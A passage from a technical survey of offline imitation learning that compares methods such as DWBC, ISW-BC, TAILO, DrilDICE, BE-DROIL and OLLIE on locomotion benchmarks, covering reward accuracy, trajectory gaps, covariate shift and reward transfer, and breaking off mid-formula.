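UDS does badly when the unlabelled set isn't much larger than the labelled one, since the extra data then doesn't make up for the bias. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to unlabelled steps with a high conservative value estimate.

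The paper that introduced UDS reports that it can beat methods that learn a reward model. In Luo and colleagues' test, it came last of the four methods that worked without the full set of true rewards, but the settings differ. Here a single demonstration supplies at most 1,000 labelled steps in datasets of up to two million, and continuous states rarely repeat exactly, so the results depend almost entirely on how the value network generalises. UDS also needs the demonstration's true rewards, which imitation methods normally don't have.

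### Reward accuracy and policy quality

If some learners do well on wrong rewards, a more accurate reward model won't necessarily produce a better policy. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, measured how reward model accuracy relates to policy performance on four simulated arm tasks like those used for ORIL. They trained many reward models, tested how well each one picked out the time steps in which the task was solved, and trained CRR on each model's labels.

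Better classifiers tended to produce better policies, but the researchers call the dependency "not very strong". Very high classification scores reliably went with good policies, but some ORIL models that classified poorly on the insertion task still led to useful ones. This made it hard to pick the best reward model in advance, and trying to do so required 59 to 101 extra episodes with a label for every time step.

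Their own reward model, TGR, uses the order of events, labelling the early part of each demonstration 0 and the rest 1. All unlabelled steps start at 0. Two models trained on separate halves of the data then relabel each other's half over several rounds. The scores of the best policies hardly changed over the rounds, but the gap between good and bad settings narrowed. A user who can't test policies may benefit more from this narrower gap than from a higher top score.

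The choice of learner mattered more than these differences between reward models. With true rewards, the ordinary actor-critic D4PG reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks and made some progress on the other two. With a learned reward, D4PG failed on all four, while CRR still did well. D4PG's failure with learned rewards makes it more likely that reward errors contributed to off-policy GAIL's failure on the ORIL datasets. Konyushkova and colleagues also attribute CRR's tolerance of such errors to the way its policy copies recorded actions.

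### DWBC's weights

If copying recorded actions is what makes a learner tolerant, one could drop the reinforcement learning and only decide which actions to copy. Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), the method of Xu and colleagues, does this with the same positive-unlabelled loss as ORIL. Its discriminator $d$ sees the state, the action and the log probability that the current policy gives to the action. The policy learns to make the discriminator's task harder, and working through that requirement gives the cloning weights

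$$\alpha-\frac{\eta}{d(1-d)}\ \text{ for demonstrated pairs},\qquad \frac{1}{1-d}\ \text{ for unlabelled pairs}.$$

Xu and colleagues keep $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights on unlabelled actions run from 1.1 to 10, and the least expert-like action still gets a ninth of the weight of the most expert-like one. The weights are not density ratios. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that a discriminator which takes the policy's probability as an input is not guaranteed to estimate the distribution of states and actions.

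In the version of the DWBC paper submitted to ICLR 2022, DWBC outscored ORIL in 26 of the 28 settings for which ORIL has a result. One walker dataset contains three expert episodes among 1,000 random ones, and seven other expert episodes serve as demonstrations. The return there was 3,078 for cloning the demonstrations, 955 for ORIL and 4,666 for DWBC. On the equivalent half-cheetah dataset, the returns were nearly equal, at 6,072, 6,013 and 6,107 respectively, so DWBC's data selection added almost nothing to cloning the seven demonstrations.

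### ISW-BC: DemoDICE's reward as a weight

Li, Xu and their team, who had re-tested ValueDICE, use a simpler rule in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (2023). ISW-BC trains the same kind of discriminator $c$ as DemoDICE and weights each pair by

$$w(s,a)=\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}\approx\frac{d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}.$$

This is the exponential of DemoDICE's reward. ISW-BC is therefore close to DemoDICE without the value function, and comparing the two gives an idea of what the value function adds.

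The theory shows what selection can achieve. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, episodes of $H$ steps, $N_E$ demonstrations and $N_S$ supplementary episodes, the shortfall from the expert's return is at most of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|H^2}{N_E}\ \text{ for cloning the demonstrations},\qquad\frac{|\mathcal S|H^2}{N_E+N_S/\mu}\ \text{ for ISW-BC},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest ratio of the expert's density to that of the supplementary policy, over the expert's own actions. With 10 demonstrations, 1,000 other episodes and $\mu=20$, selection is worth 50 extra demonstrations and the bound shrinks sixfold. Cloning everything, by contrast, can leave a gap that no amount of data closes.

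The result for ISW-BC assumes that the discriminator can separate expert-like pairs from the rest. If the discriminator only memorises the demonstrations, it gives every other pair a weight of zero, and ISW-BC becomes ordinary cloning of the demonstrations. The bound also still contains $H^2$, so selecting data reduces compounding error but doesn't change how it grows with $H$.

In their locomotion tests, Li, Xu and colleagues combined one expert trajectory with two kinds of extra data. The replay data contains a million steps from an expert's training. The noisy data contains ten clean expert trajectories and five in which random actions replace the recorded ones. The study also includes similar tests built from five Atari games. The table gives average scores as a percentage of expert performance.

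| Data | Cloning the demonstrations | Cloning everything | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, replay | 38 | 92 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| Locomotion, noisy | 38 | 35 | 49 | 62 | 69 |
| Atari, replay | 32 | 50 | 48 | 7 | 50 |
| Atari, noisy | 32 | 27 | 31 | 16 | 36 |

The replay rows don't distinguish the better methods, because cloning all the data does about as well as any of them. On the noisy data, ISW-BC beats DemoDICE on average without a value function. However, the way the data was corrupted favors ISW-BC. A false action is recorded with the same state and next state as the true one, so a value function can't favor either, and only a classifier that looks at actions can help. Rewards that depend only on states, such as ORIL's and OTR's, would rate both actions equally. The experiments don't include a two-stage pipeline, so they don't show how much this would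 hurt its performance.

In the RelaxDICE experiments, by contrast, similar weighting did far worse than DemoDICE on three of the four bodies. The weighted policies scored much like clones of the whole mixture, as though the discriminator had hardly separated the two kinds of data. If the discriminator had memorised the demonstration, they would have resembled clones of the demonstration instead. Weighted cloning may therefore look better or worse than DemoDICE depending on the quality of the discriminator.

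### Joining parts of different episodes

Cloning selected data is enough when the data contains whole good episodes that resemble the demonstration. The DWBC and ISW-BC tests mostly meet this condition, and so do D4RL's medium-expert datasets. This condition explains why cloning the best tenth of the episodes performed nearly as well as OTR on locomotion.

Value learning helps more when no single episode does the whole task. Suppose a demonstration runs from the middle of a maze to the exit. One recorded episode goes from the entrance to the middle and then into a dead end, and another goes straight from the entrance into the dead end. Both episodes fail, so ranking them by return doesn't favour either. Density ratios don't help at the entrance, because the expert was never there. But if reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and the exit is two steps from the middle, then at $\gamma=0.9$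 the middle has a value of 0.9. The step from the entrance towards the middle has a value of 0.81, while the step into the dead end has a value of 0. A value function can therefore join the first part of a failed episode to the demonstration.

The Antmaze results are consistent with this, where OTR with IQL scored almost four times as high as plain cloning. Xu and colleagues also concede that DWBC can't learn to recover once the policy reaches a state unlike any in the recordings.

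*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an intermediate option, ILID, which selects actions by the states they lead to rather than by their likeness to expert actions. In the maze, this rule can keep the step from the entrance to the middle because the expert visited the middle. The paper reports that ILID beat existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five, and took about as long to run as behavioural cloning. These results suggest that much of the benefit of joining episodes is available without a full value function, at least where useful behaviour soon leads back to the expert's path.

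*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) similarly objects that density ratios discard good actions because the expert did something else. It instead weights each recorded action by an estimate of whether that action is better than the current policy's choice. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) addresses the problem by joining trajectories at the level of states.

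### Controls for a fair comparison

A study that attributes its results to a learned reward should also run the same learner on the same data with a constant reward and with the true reward, handling episode endings the same way in every run. The learned reward's contribution is how far its score rises from the constant-reward score toward the true-reward score. On the half-cheetah, zero-reward IQL scores 132, OTR 174 and the true reward 178, so OTR's labels close about 90% of the gap. This figure is rough because the zero-reward score comes from a different group's runs. On the hopper, zero reward isn't a sufficient baseline, because a constant positive reward could score much higher.

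A direct objective needs a different control: cloning weighted by the same discriminator, with no value function. If this does as well as DemoDICE, DemoDICE's performance comes from the discriminator. The comparison should also include regularised cloning of the demonstrations and cloning of all the data, because weak versions of these have often made other methods look good. The type of model used for cloning also matters. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a window of recent steps, cannot tell good episodes from bad when all rewards are zero. It still scored a total of 613 on the nine datasets in Li, Misra and colleagues' tests, compared with 470 for ordinary cloning.

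The datasets should include some on which training with wrong rewards gives poor results. Li, Misra and colleagues propose measuring how well a dataset tolerates wrong rewards by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst result with wrong rewards. On normalised scores, with 100 as the best, ATAC gives $100/(100-91.5)\approx 12$ for the hopper's medium data and $100/(100-41)\approx 1.7$ for the half-cheetah's medium-expert data. A high score on the hopper data is weak evidence that a reward is right, because ATAC's worst result there with wrong rewards was still 91.5.

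Finally, each method should get the same amount of tuning, ideally without access to the true return. DWBC's discriminator offers one way to tune without it. Xu and colleagues gave the discriminator the expert's states and actions, together with the probability that a candidate policy assigns to those actions. On each of three tasks, its average output correctly ranked almost every pair among nine trained policies. But this test favours policies that act like the demonstrator, so it could reject one that does the task equally well in another way.

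## Incomplete trajectories and shifted data

Almost all the comparisons so far used recordings with every step present and in order. Logs from real machines often have gaps because sensors fail or somebody saves only part of a run. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, by Yan, Schwing and Wang, tests how gaps affect DICE methods and proposes an alternative called TAILO.

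### Why a gap upsets DICE training

With $\alpha=0$, the value step of DemoDICE, and of SMODICE with its Kullback–Leibler penalty, minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\bigl(r+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)\bigr)\right].$$

In a continuous task hardly any state occurs twice, so a state in the middle of a recording usually enters this loss only twice, as the next state $s'$ of the previous step and as the current state $s$ of its own step. Lowering its value shrinks the first exponential and enlarges the second, and training settles where the two effects balance. If the state's own step is missing, only the first effect remains, and training can lower the value indefinitely. The state just after the gap appears only as a current state, so training can raise its value indefinitely.

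Suppose an episode moves from state 1 to state 2, but the step out of state 2 is missing. With $\gamma=0.99$, set $\nu(1)=-100$ and $\nu(2)=-101.01$. The exponent is then $r-0.99\times 101.01+100=r$, the same as if both values were zero. But if every episode starts in state 1, the first term of the loss has fallen by $0.01\times 100=1$. Doubling both values lowers it by another 1, and larger multiples lower it further without limit, so the loss has no minimum. In terms of occupancy, the recorded steps can't satisfy the flow condition because they enter state 2 but none leaves it.

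A complete episode of 1,000 steps also ends in a state with no step after it, but the same trick would require a final value of about $-2.3$ million there, which a network is unlikely to reach. Gaps do more harm because they put states with no next step close to the start.

None of the obvious ways to repair a trajectory with missing steps works well. Joining the states on either side of the gap teaches the learner a transition that can't happen. Treating the gap as the end of an episode may teach it to stop halfway through the task. A model that predicts the missing action can't handle two missing steps in a row.

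Yan and colleagues argue that ValueDICE and DemoDICE share the flaw because both take the logarithm of the average of an exponential. They ran their deletion tests on SMODICE and LobsDICE, a related method that matches pairs of successive states.

### Deleting steps

The tests used the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant. The data was Ma and colleagues' mixture of expert and random steps, with one demonstration that had no actions. Yan and colleagues deleted one in every 20, 10, 5, 3 or 2 state-action pairs from the unlabelled data, removing between 5% and 50% of it.

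TAILO beat all the other methods overall, and its performance stayed largely stable as more data went missing. SMODICE and LobsDICE often collapsed. The paper reports these results as learning curves over three runs and scores a run as zero from the point where it crashes. A low average for a DICE method can therefore mean that some runs crashed, not that all of them learned badly.

More missing data didn't always do more damage. SMODICE collapsed on the walker with a fifth of the data missing but still worked with a third missing. The collapse coincided with diverging values, which supports the explanation above. Yan and colleagues think SMODICE sometimes survives because a neural network gives similar states similar values, so states with complete records can keep the values of similar states from drifting.

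A second set of tests kept the unlabelled data complete but cut the demonstration from 1,000 steps to about 100. The remaining steps came from its start and end, for example the first 50 and last 50 steps, or the first step and the last 100. TAILO often did about as well as with the whole demonstration, while SMODICE and LobsDICE were unstable.

The discriminator is the likelier cause of SMODICE's trouble here, because the demonstration is used only to train it. Dead ends can't be the cause, since the value step takes all its transitions from the unlabelled data. TAILO trains its discriminator more carefully, and when Yan and colleagues replaced its positive-unlabelled loss with an ordinary one, TAILO did poorly on the hopper task with only the first and last 50 steps of the demonstration. The task is also easier than it sounds, because a running hopper repeats the same cycle of states, so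 100 steps can contain most of what there is to imitate. A maze demonstration missing its middle 900 steps would be a harder test.

### How TAILO weights actions

TAILO has no value function. It trains a first discriminator with the positive-unlabelled loss, including the floor that ORIL leaves out, and uses it to rank the unlabelled recordings by their average score. The lowest 80% become "safe" negatives, and a second discriminator $c$ learns to tell the demonstration from them. With $R(s)=\log\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)}$, the weight of a recorded action is

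$$W(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\,e^{\alpha R(s_{i+j})},$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 0.998 and $\alpha=1.25$ sets how strongly high scores stand out. Once the recording ends, the sum keeps repeating its last state. The policy then comes from weighted behavioural cloning on all the unlabelled data.

A state with $c=0.9$ contributes 15.6 to the sum before discounting, and one with $c=0.1$ contributes 0.064. If a recording spends 100 steps in states with $c=0.1$ and then stays in states with $c=0.9$, its opening action gets a weight of about 6,390. If it never leaves the low-scoring states, that weight is 32. TAILO can thus give good openings more weight than bad ones even though all the recordings look alike at the start. When Yan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, so that each action's weight depended only on its own state, performance dropped sharply.

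A missing step has little effect on this sum, because the later scores move up one place and each one's contribution changes by only 0.2%. The repeated last state has a larger effect. If a hopper falls 20 steps after an action, the fallen state carries 96% of the discount weight in that action's sum. This helps reject falls, but a recording that stops just before the fall would end on an upright state and could get nearly full credit. The deletion tests didn't check this case because they removed steps at regular intervals.

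TAILO belongs with DWBC and ISW-BC, the methods that clone selected data. Unlike them, it credits an action with what followed it in the same recording. It can't credit an action with what happened in a different recording, as a value function can, so it relies on the unlabelled data containing good trajectories or long stretches of them. TAILO labels states before training the policy, but it isn't a two-stage pipeline in the sense used here because it has no separately chosen offline reinforcement learning algorithm. It isn't a direct imitation method either, because its weights don't come from minimising a distance between occupancies.

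TAILO's results on complete data fit this description. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with the best episode as the demonstration, its scores total 669. That is level with cloning the best tenth of the episodes in Luo and colleagues' runs, slightly below OTR with IQL, and well above DemoDICE. Yan and colleagues report that TAILO consistently beat OTR, but they tested OTR on mixtures of expert and random data, where it performed poorly.

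TAILO also had some advantages in training. Its discriminators trained for a total of 50,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for those of SMODICE and ORIL, and its policy used a small weight decay, while the DICE policies used none. Yan and colleagues checked that TAILO's larger batches didn't explain its lead, but they don't report checking weight decay, which made a large difference to cloning in the ValueDICE re-test.

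### What a two-stage pipeline needs from a recording

ORIL did worse than TAILO in the deletion tests, but it often diverged on complete trajectories too, so these results are weak evidence about how it handles gaps. Giving ORIL TAILO's discriminator barely helped, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the policy step accounts for most of the difference. They list TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, as ORIL's policy learner. CRR or IQL might have done much better with the same reward labels.

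OTR's only tests in that study used complete recordings. What follows about gaps is therefore reasoning from the formulas, not a test result.

A classifier that scores single states, like ORIL's, doesn't require the states before or after, so gaps in a trajectory only reduce the number of training examples.

Optimal transport compares whole recordings, so its labels depend on which states are missing. Thinning an episode evenly should hardly change its labels, because the remaining states share the mass and still span the same range. Losing one long stretch is worse. Suppose the demonstration visits positions 0 to 10 on a line, and an unlabelled episode matches it perfectly but stops after position 5. Part of the episode's mass then has to move to positions 6 to 10, at an average cost of 2.5 per step. Min-Dist would assign zero cost, since every recorded state has an exact match in the demonstration,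 so it should handle incomplete episodes better.

IQL needs next states because it values an action partly by the state that followed. If the step starting from that next state is missing, IQL never trains the state's value directly, and the estimate depends on how the network generalizes from similar states. Errors in that estimate can spread to earlier steps in the trajectory. But IQL's update changes only the current step's estimate, not the next state's value, so the loss doesn't push that value towards infinity as the DICE loss does. A pipeline with a per-state reward and IQL should therefore degrade gradually as more steps go missing. Scattered gaps should have little effect on plain cloning, which needs only state-action pairs.

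### Worst-case weighting

A dataset can also misrepresent the expert by containing too many examples of some situations and too few of others. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026; presented at NeurIPS 2024) studies this problem when every recorded action is still the expert's. Matching occupancies makes little sense here, because the learner would match the skewed proportions.

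Their method, DrilDICE, protects the policy against the worst proportions that are still plausible. Let $C_\pi(s)$ be the policy's cloning error in state $s$ and $d^D$ the distribution of the data. DrilDICE solves

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{d}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[C_\pi(s)\right]-\alpha\,D_f\bigl(d\,\|\,d^D\bigr),$$

where $D_f$ measures the distance between distributions and $d$ has to satisfy the flow condition. Without that condition, the maximisation could put all its weight on the one state where the policy is worst. The expert's true occupancy satisfies it, so a policy with a small error under every such $d$ also has a small error where the expert really goes.

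The solution resembles DemoDICE with the cloning error in place of the reward. A value function $\nu$ gives $e=C_\pi(s)+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)$, and for the distance Seo and colleagues use on locomotion, a recorded step gets the weight

$$w=\max\left(0,\;1+\tanh^{-1}\left(\frac{2e}{\alpha}\right)\right).$$

A step with $e=0$ has weight 1, one with $e=0.4\alpha$ has weight 2.1, and one with $e=-0.4\alpha$ has weight 0. Training therefore gives extra weight to states where the policy errs and to states that lead there. It alternates between updating $\nu$ and updating the policy.

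In a small grid world with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised the third room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. DrilDICE scored 95.0 out of 100, compared with 89.7 for DemoDICE and 88.5 for cloning. In the worst quarter of episodes, they scored 80.2, 59.6 and 55.3 respectively. As a control, Seo and colleagues tried the opposite rule, which favours states where the policy already does well, and it scored 94.2. Most of the gain in this environment may therefore come from the flow condition rather than preparing for the worst case.

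The D4RL tests separate the two ideas better. Seo and colleagues altered expert data for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah in three ways. They split the data into two groups by how close each state or action was to a reference point, and set one group's share to 10%, 50% or 90%. They also sampled single time steps, either evenly across each trajectory or mostly from its early, middle or late part. Finally, they cut the trajectories into short, fixed-length segments and varied how many they gave each method. The table gives D4RL scores for the rebalanced data and the sampled time steps, averaged over the three robots and, in the first two rows, over the three shares. DR-BC is distributionally robust behavioural cloning, which also optimises for the worst case but without the flow condition.

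| Change to the expert data | Cloning | DemoDICE | DR-BC | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced by state | 27.4 | 25.8 | 29.4 | 54.3 |
| Rebalanced by action | 30.3 | 24.7 | 30.0 | 59.8 |
| Steps sampled evenly over time | 30.5 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Mostly early steps | 55.1 | 50.6 | 48.0 | 69.0 |
| Mostly middle steps | 12.1 | 16.3 | 12.9 | 27.9 |
| Mostly late steps | 12.4 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 29.5 |

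DrilDICE had the best mean score in 28 of the 30 settings behind the table. The opposite rule did badly here, never scoring above 26, and DR-BC did no better than cloning on average. Both the worst-case aim and the flow condition seem to matter on these tasks.

DemoDICE scored slightly below cloning on average, but Seo and colleagues ran it without any unlabelled data. Its discriminator therefore had nothing to separate from the demonstrations, and the method could only match the skewed demonstrations. The scores confirm that matching doesn't correct a skew, but they don't show how DemoDICE would do with a good supplementary dataset.

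These tests also qualify the argument about gaps, because they show that missing successors don't always ruin a DICE method. Sampling scattered time steps leaves most next states with no recorded step that starts from them. DemoDICE and DrilDICE both train a value function on such data, yet DemoDICE scored about the same as cloning, and DrilDICE did much better than both.

In Seo and colleagues' plots for the short segments, DrilDICE's score rose steadily with the number of segments. Its error in copying the expert was lower than or similar to that of the other methods, but a smaller error was only weakly associated with a higher return.

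Reweighting can't replace missing data. On the half-cheetah, DrilDICE scored 77.1 when the data had mostly early steps and 5.7 when it had mostly late ones. Every test episode begins at the start, and the late data has few examples of how to get moving.

### Changed dynamics

The environment may differ between the recordings and the test. Yan and colleagues used demonstrations from the altered bodies in Ma and colleagues' work, including the half-cheetah with a shortened torso. A normal half-cheetah can't reach some of that body's states, so the coverage assumption fails. TAILO did best on all three tasks. Yan and colleagues also trained on one version of the simulated kitchen and tested on another that fills different entries of the state vector with zeros, and only TAILO and behavioral cloning still worked.

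In those tests, the unlabelled data still came from the learner's own body. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, study a harder case, where the learner has only expert data from the original environment and must act in a changed one. Their method, BE-DROIL, applies the same worst-case idea as DrilDICE to uncertainty about the transition rule. The "balance equation" in the title is the flow condition.

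The method assumes that each action's distribution over next states changes by at most $\rho'$ in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. It also assumes that the expert's original policy remains the one to copy. Under these assumptions, the expert's occupancy shifts by at most $\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. Writing the occupancy over triples $(s,a,s')$ removes the unknown transition rule from the flow condition, so the method can train on the original data alone. As in DrilDICE, a value function supplies the weights for behavior cloning.

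At $\gamma=0.99$, a change of 0.001 allows the occupancy to shift by 0.1, and a change of 0.01 allows a shift of 1, the largest possible. The assumption also fits the test environments poorly. MuJoCo's transitions are almost deterministic, and two deterministic rules that lead to different points are at distance 1 however close the points are. Even slightly stronger gravity is therefore too large a change for the theory to be useful, so the evidence for BE-DROIL on these tasks has to come from the experiments.

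Agrawal and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 8,000 expert samples per body and changed one physical property at a time:

| Body | Properties changed |
|---|---|
| Hopper | gravity, joint damping, thigh stiffness |
| Ant | ankle stiffness, hip stiffness, actuator range |
| Walker | gravity, actuator range, foot-joint damping |
| Half-cheetah | back stiffness, joint damping, friction |

Agrawal and colleagues plot the average return over 100 episodes against the size of each change, without a table of scores. Cloning's return dropped sharply on every body. DR-BC declined more slowly, and BE-DROIL declined least on the hopper, ant and walker, with nearly constant returns on the ant. On the half-cheetah, BE-DROIL did best under changed stiffness but declined faster than DR-BC under stronger damping and friction. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to BE-DROIL's settings, which they tuned on the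 ant and kept for every body, while DR-BC had its own settings for each. They say that slight retuning removes most of the difference, but a user would need to know the new dynamics to do this.

The comparison leaves out DemoDICE, a two-stage pipeline and DrilDICE, which shares most of BE-DROIL's components. BE-DROIL's policy network also used a different activation function and larger batches than the two baselines. A control with all of BE-DROIL's weights set to 1 would show how much of its robustness comes from the worst-case weighting.

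## Reusing the learned reward: new settings, online training and added goals

BE-DROIL prepares a single policy for a range of possible changes. With an explicit reward, one can instead keep the reward and train a new policy after the environment changes. Ideally, the reward captures the expert's goal, which should still apply to a robot with a different leg or a task with an extra rule. Whether the reward captures that goal depends on which reward the method found.

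### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*OLLIE* (Yue, Hua and colleagues, 2024) defines reward ambiguity as the existence of a large set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to this set, because every policy is optimal under it. Multiplying any reward in the set by ten gives another reward in it.

Shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It adds $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ to the reward at every step, where $\phi$ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\phi(s_0)$, as they do in ValueDICE's derivation. The agent's actions can't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. No amount of demonstration data from one environment can rule out such a reward.

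Problems arise when the environment changes. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, the right one leading to room C and the left one to room B. The expert presses the right button because reaching C earns 1. Let $\phi$ be 10 in C and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.9$. Pressing the right button then earns $1+0.9\times 10=10$, and the step out of C earns $-10$, or $-9$ after discounting, so the total is still 1. Pressing the left button earns 0.

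If someone swaps the wires, a reward learned as a table of states and actions still gives 10 for pressing right. But pressing right now leads to B, where no later step cancels the 10, while pressing left leads to C and totals $-9$. The agent therefore goes to the wrong room, even though the reward explained the expert's behaviour perfectly. A reward that depended only on the room reached would have led it to the right one.

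Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses this idea. Its discriminator contains a reward that depends only on the state, plus a separate term that can absorb the shaping. The guarantee of transfer requires the true reward to depend only on the state too, so it doesn't cover rewards that penalize a robot for effort. It also requires the environment's states to connect in certain ways.

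In the AIRL transfer experiments, Fu, Luo and Levine moved a wall in a maze and disabled two legs of a simulated ant, then trained new policies on the rewards learned before these changes. State-only rewards transferred much better than rewards that also depended on the action. But AIRL, like GAIL, interacts with the original environment while it learns the reward, so these results aren't evidence that a reward learned from a fixed dataset would transfer.

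### Density ratios belong to their dataset

DemoDICE's log-ratio reward changes with the dataset, even when the expert and the task stay the same. For example, a state-action pair with density 0.5 under the expert has a reward of $\log(0.5/0.1)=1.61$ if its density in the data is 0.1, but $\log(0.5/0.8)=-0.47$ in a better dataset where its density is 0.8.

The density in the reward does no harm within DemoDICE, because the penalty contains the same density and cancels it. Using the reward with another dataset, or in a learner with a different penalty, removes this cancellation.

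The reward also depends on the original dynamics, because the expert's occupancy depends on them. A robot with a heavier leg may have to pass through states that the expert never visited, and a log-ratio reward assigns those states low values even if they are now part of the best route.

Distance rewards are easier to move to new data. OTR's raw labels depend only on the demonstration and the episode, so the user can score recordings from another dataset with the same demonstration, but must redo the rescaling. But distance rewards don't solve the problem of changed dynamics. If a wall now blocks the expert's path, an episode that follows the path up to the wall still gets good labels for most of its steps.

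### From offline pretraining to online practice

A robot trained on recordings with a two-stage pipeline could keep its learned reward and continue with online reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues argue against this because of extrapolation error. The reward network fits the recorded state-action pairs, but its output can be badly wrong for other pairs, which the agent soon reaches when it starts to practise. Yue and colleagues add that the methods that avoid this problem rely on complex optimisation with a learned model of the environment, and that offline reward learning tends to be unstable and sensitive to its settings.

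Pretraining a policy by direct imitation and then fine-tuning it with GAIL also causes problems, because GAIL starts with a random discriminator. The discriminator's first rewards have nothing to do with the pretrained policy, so the first updates damage that policy. Yue and colleagues pretrained policies with DWBC, ISW-BC and MLIRL, which learns a reward with the help of an environment model. All of them got worse when fine-tuned with GAIL. The researchers fixed the problem by running each policy for more than 100 trajectories and training the discriminator on the results before fine-tuning.

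GAIL supplied the online reward even for MLIRL, which had already learned one. The experiment therefore shows the downside of learning a new reward from scratch, but it doesn't test whether MLIRL's reward would have worked.

OLLIE obtains a suitable discriminator without those extra trajectories. It starts from DemoDICE's objective with $\alpha=0$ and uses the identity

$$e^{x-1}=\max_{y>0}\,\bigl(xy-y\log y\bigr)$$

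to remove the exponential around the next state's value. With $x$ outside the exponential, one recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate, which DemoDICE's loss doesn't allow. The price is a return to two networks that optimise the same objective in opposite directions, as in ValueDICE. The second network, $y$, estimates how much more common a pair is under the learned policy than in the data, and it also supplies the weights for cloning.

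The discriminator can then be computed from the ratio of expert to data frequency divided by the ratio of learner to data frequency. Suppose a pair is 5 times as common under the expert as in the data, and twice as common under the learned policy as in the data. The pair is then 2.5 times as common under the expert as under the learner, so GAIL's reward for it should be $\log 2.5=0.92$. DemoDICE's fixed reward would be $\log 5=1.61$, which doesn't depend on how often the learner already visits the pair. OLLIE's first step is to estimate this fixed reward, although Yue and colleagues describe the method as avoiding reward inference. OLLIE doesn't carry the reward into online training unchanged.

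In the offline tests, each method had one expert trajectory for locomotion or ten for the robot hand, plus 1,000 imperfect trajectories. The table averages D4RL scores over 16 locomotion settings and 8 hand settings. CSIL, like MLIRL, learns a reward.

| Method | Locomotion | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| DWBC | 55.0 | 12.8 |
| ISW-BC | 68.8 | 14.4 |
| CSIL | 56.8 | 22.5 |
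| MLIRL | 66.5 | 6.1 |
| OLLIE | 84.2 | 45.7 |

OLLIE had the best mean in 20 of the 24 settings. But the table doesn't show that learning a reward offline is a mistake, since MLIRL roughly ties with ISW-BC on locomotion and CSIL beats both data-weighting methods on the hand tasks. The comparison leaves out DemoDICE and any pipeline that uses IQL, and its cloning scores for locomotion are again suspiciously low.

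Once online training began, OLLIE avoided the initial drop in performance and often reached the expert's level within ten episodes. It also did well on two camera-based robot arm tasks where GAIL failed when trained from scratch. Yue and colleagues note that GAIL's adversarial training can still be unstable and need a lot of online practice.

### Errors that practice doesn't correct

Online training corrects overestimated values, but it doesn't correct errors in a fixed reward model. If the model gives a useless action a score of 8, the agent gets 8 each time it tries the action. A strong learner finds and exploits such errors because they raise its reward just as real success does.

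GAIL has some protection against this. If the learner starts visiting a state more often because the discriminator wrongly scores it highly, the discriminator's next updates lower the reward there. A pipeline gives up this correction so that its learned reward can be kept and reused.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether reward errors harm freer learners more. In Konyushkova and colleagues' tests, D4PG failed with a learned reward while CRR still did well, which fits this idea. But D2-Imitation trained online with a fixed discriminator and did at least as well as DAC. Its rewards are only 0 or 1, which limits the size of any single error, although a learner could still collect many incorrect 1s.

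### Moving to a different body

A direct method can also reuse what it has learned. In AdaptDICE, Chu and colleagues average cloning weights from a source robot with plenty of data and a target robot with very little. The source data contains 400 expert trajectories and 2,000 imperfect ones. The target data contains one expert trajectory and either 60 or 101 imperfect ones, most of them random. The robots can differ in their dynamics and number of joints, so their states and actions may have different dimensions.

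AdaptDICE doesn't carry over the reward. It trains a new discriminator on the target data and keeps two other things from the source robot, a Q-function and the cloning weights. To use them it needs a translation, so it learns a mapping $G$ from target states to source states and a mapping $H$ from target states and actions to source actions. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

$$\Bigl|\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\mathrm{src}}(G(s'),H(s',a'))\bigr]-Q_{\mathrm{src}}(G(s),H(s,a))\,\Bigr|.$$

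Translated target steps, paired with the target's rewards, should be consistent with the source robot's Q-function. Reusing a learned reward on a different robot body would also require a translation, because a reward network trained on one body's states doesn't work on another body's states.

In theory, the share $\beta$ given to the source weights in the average should depend on which set is closer to the correct weights, and an error bound then guarantees a result no worse than the better of the two. Nobody knows the correct weights, so in practice Chu and colleagues substitute the target's latest estimate. The share becomes

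$$\beta=\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{tar}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{src}}+\Delta_{\mathrm{tar}}},$$

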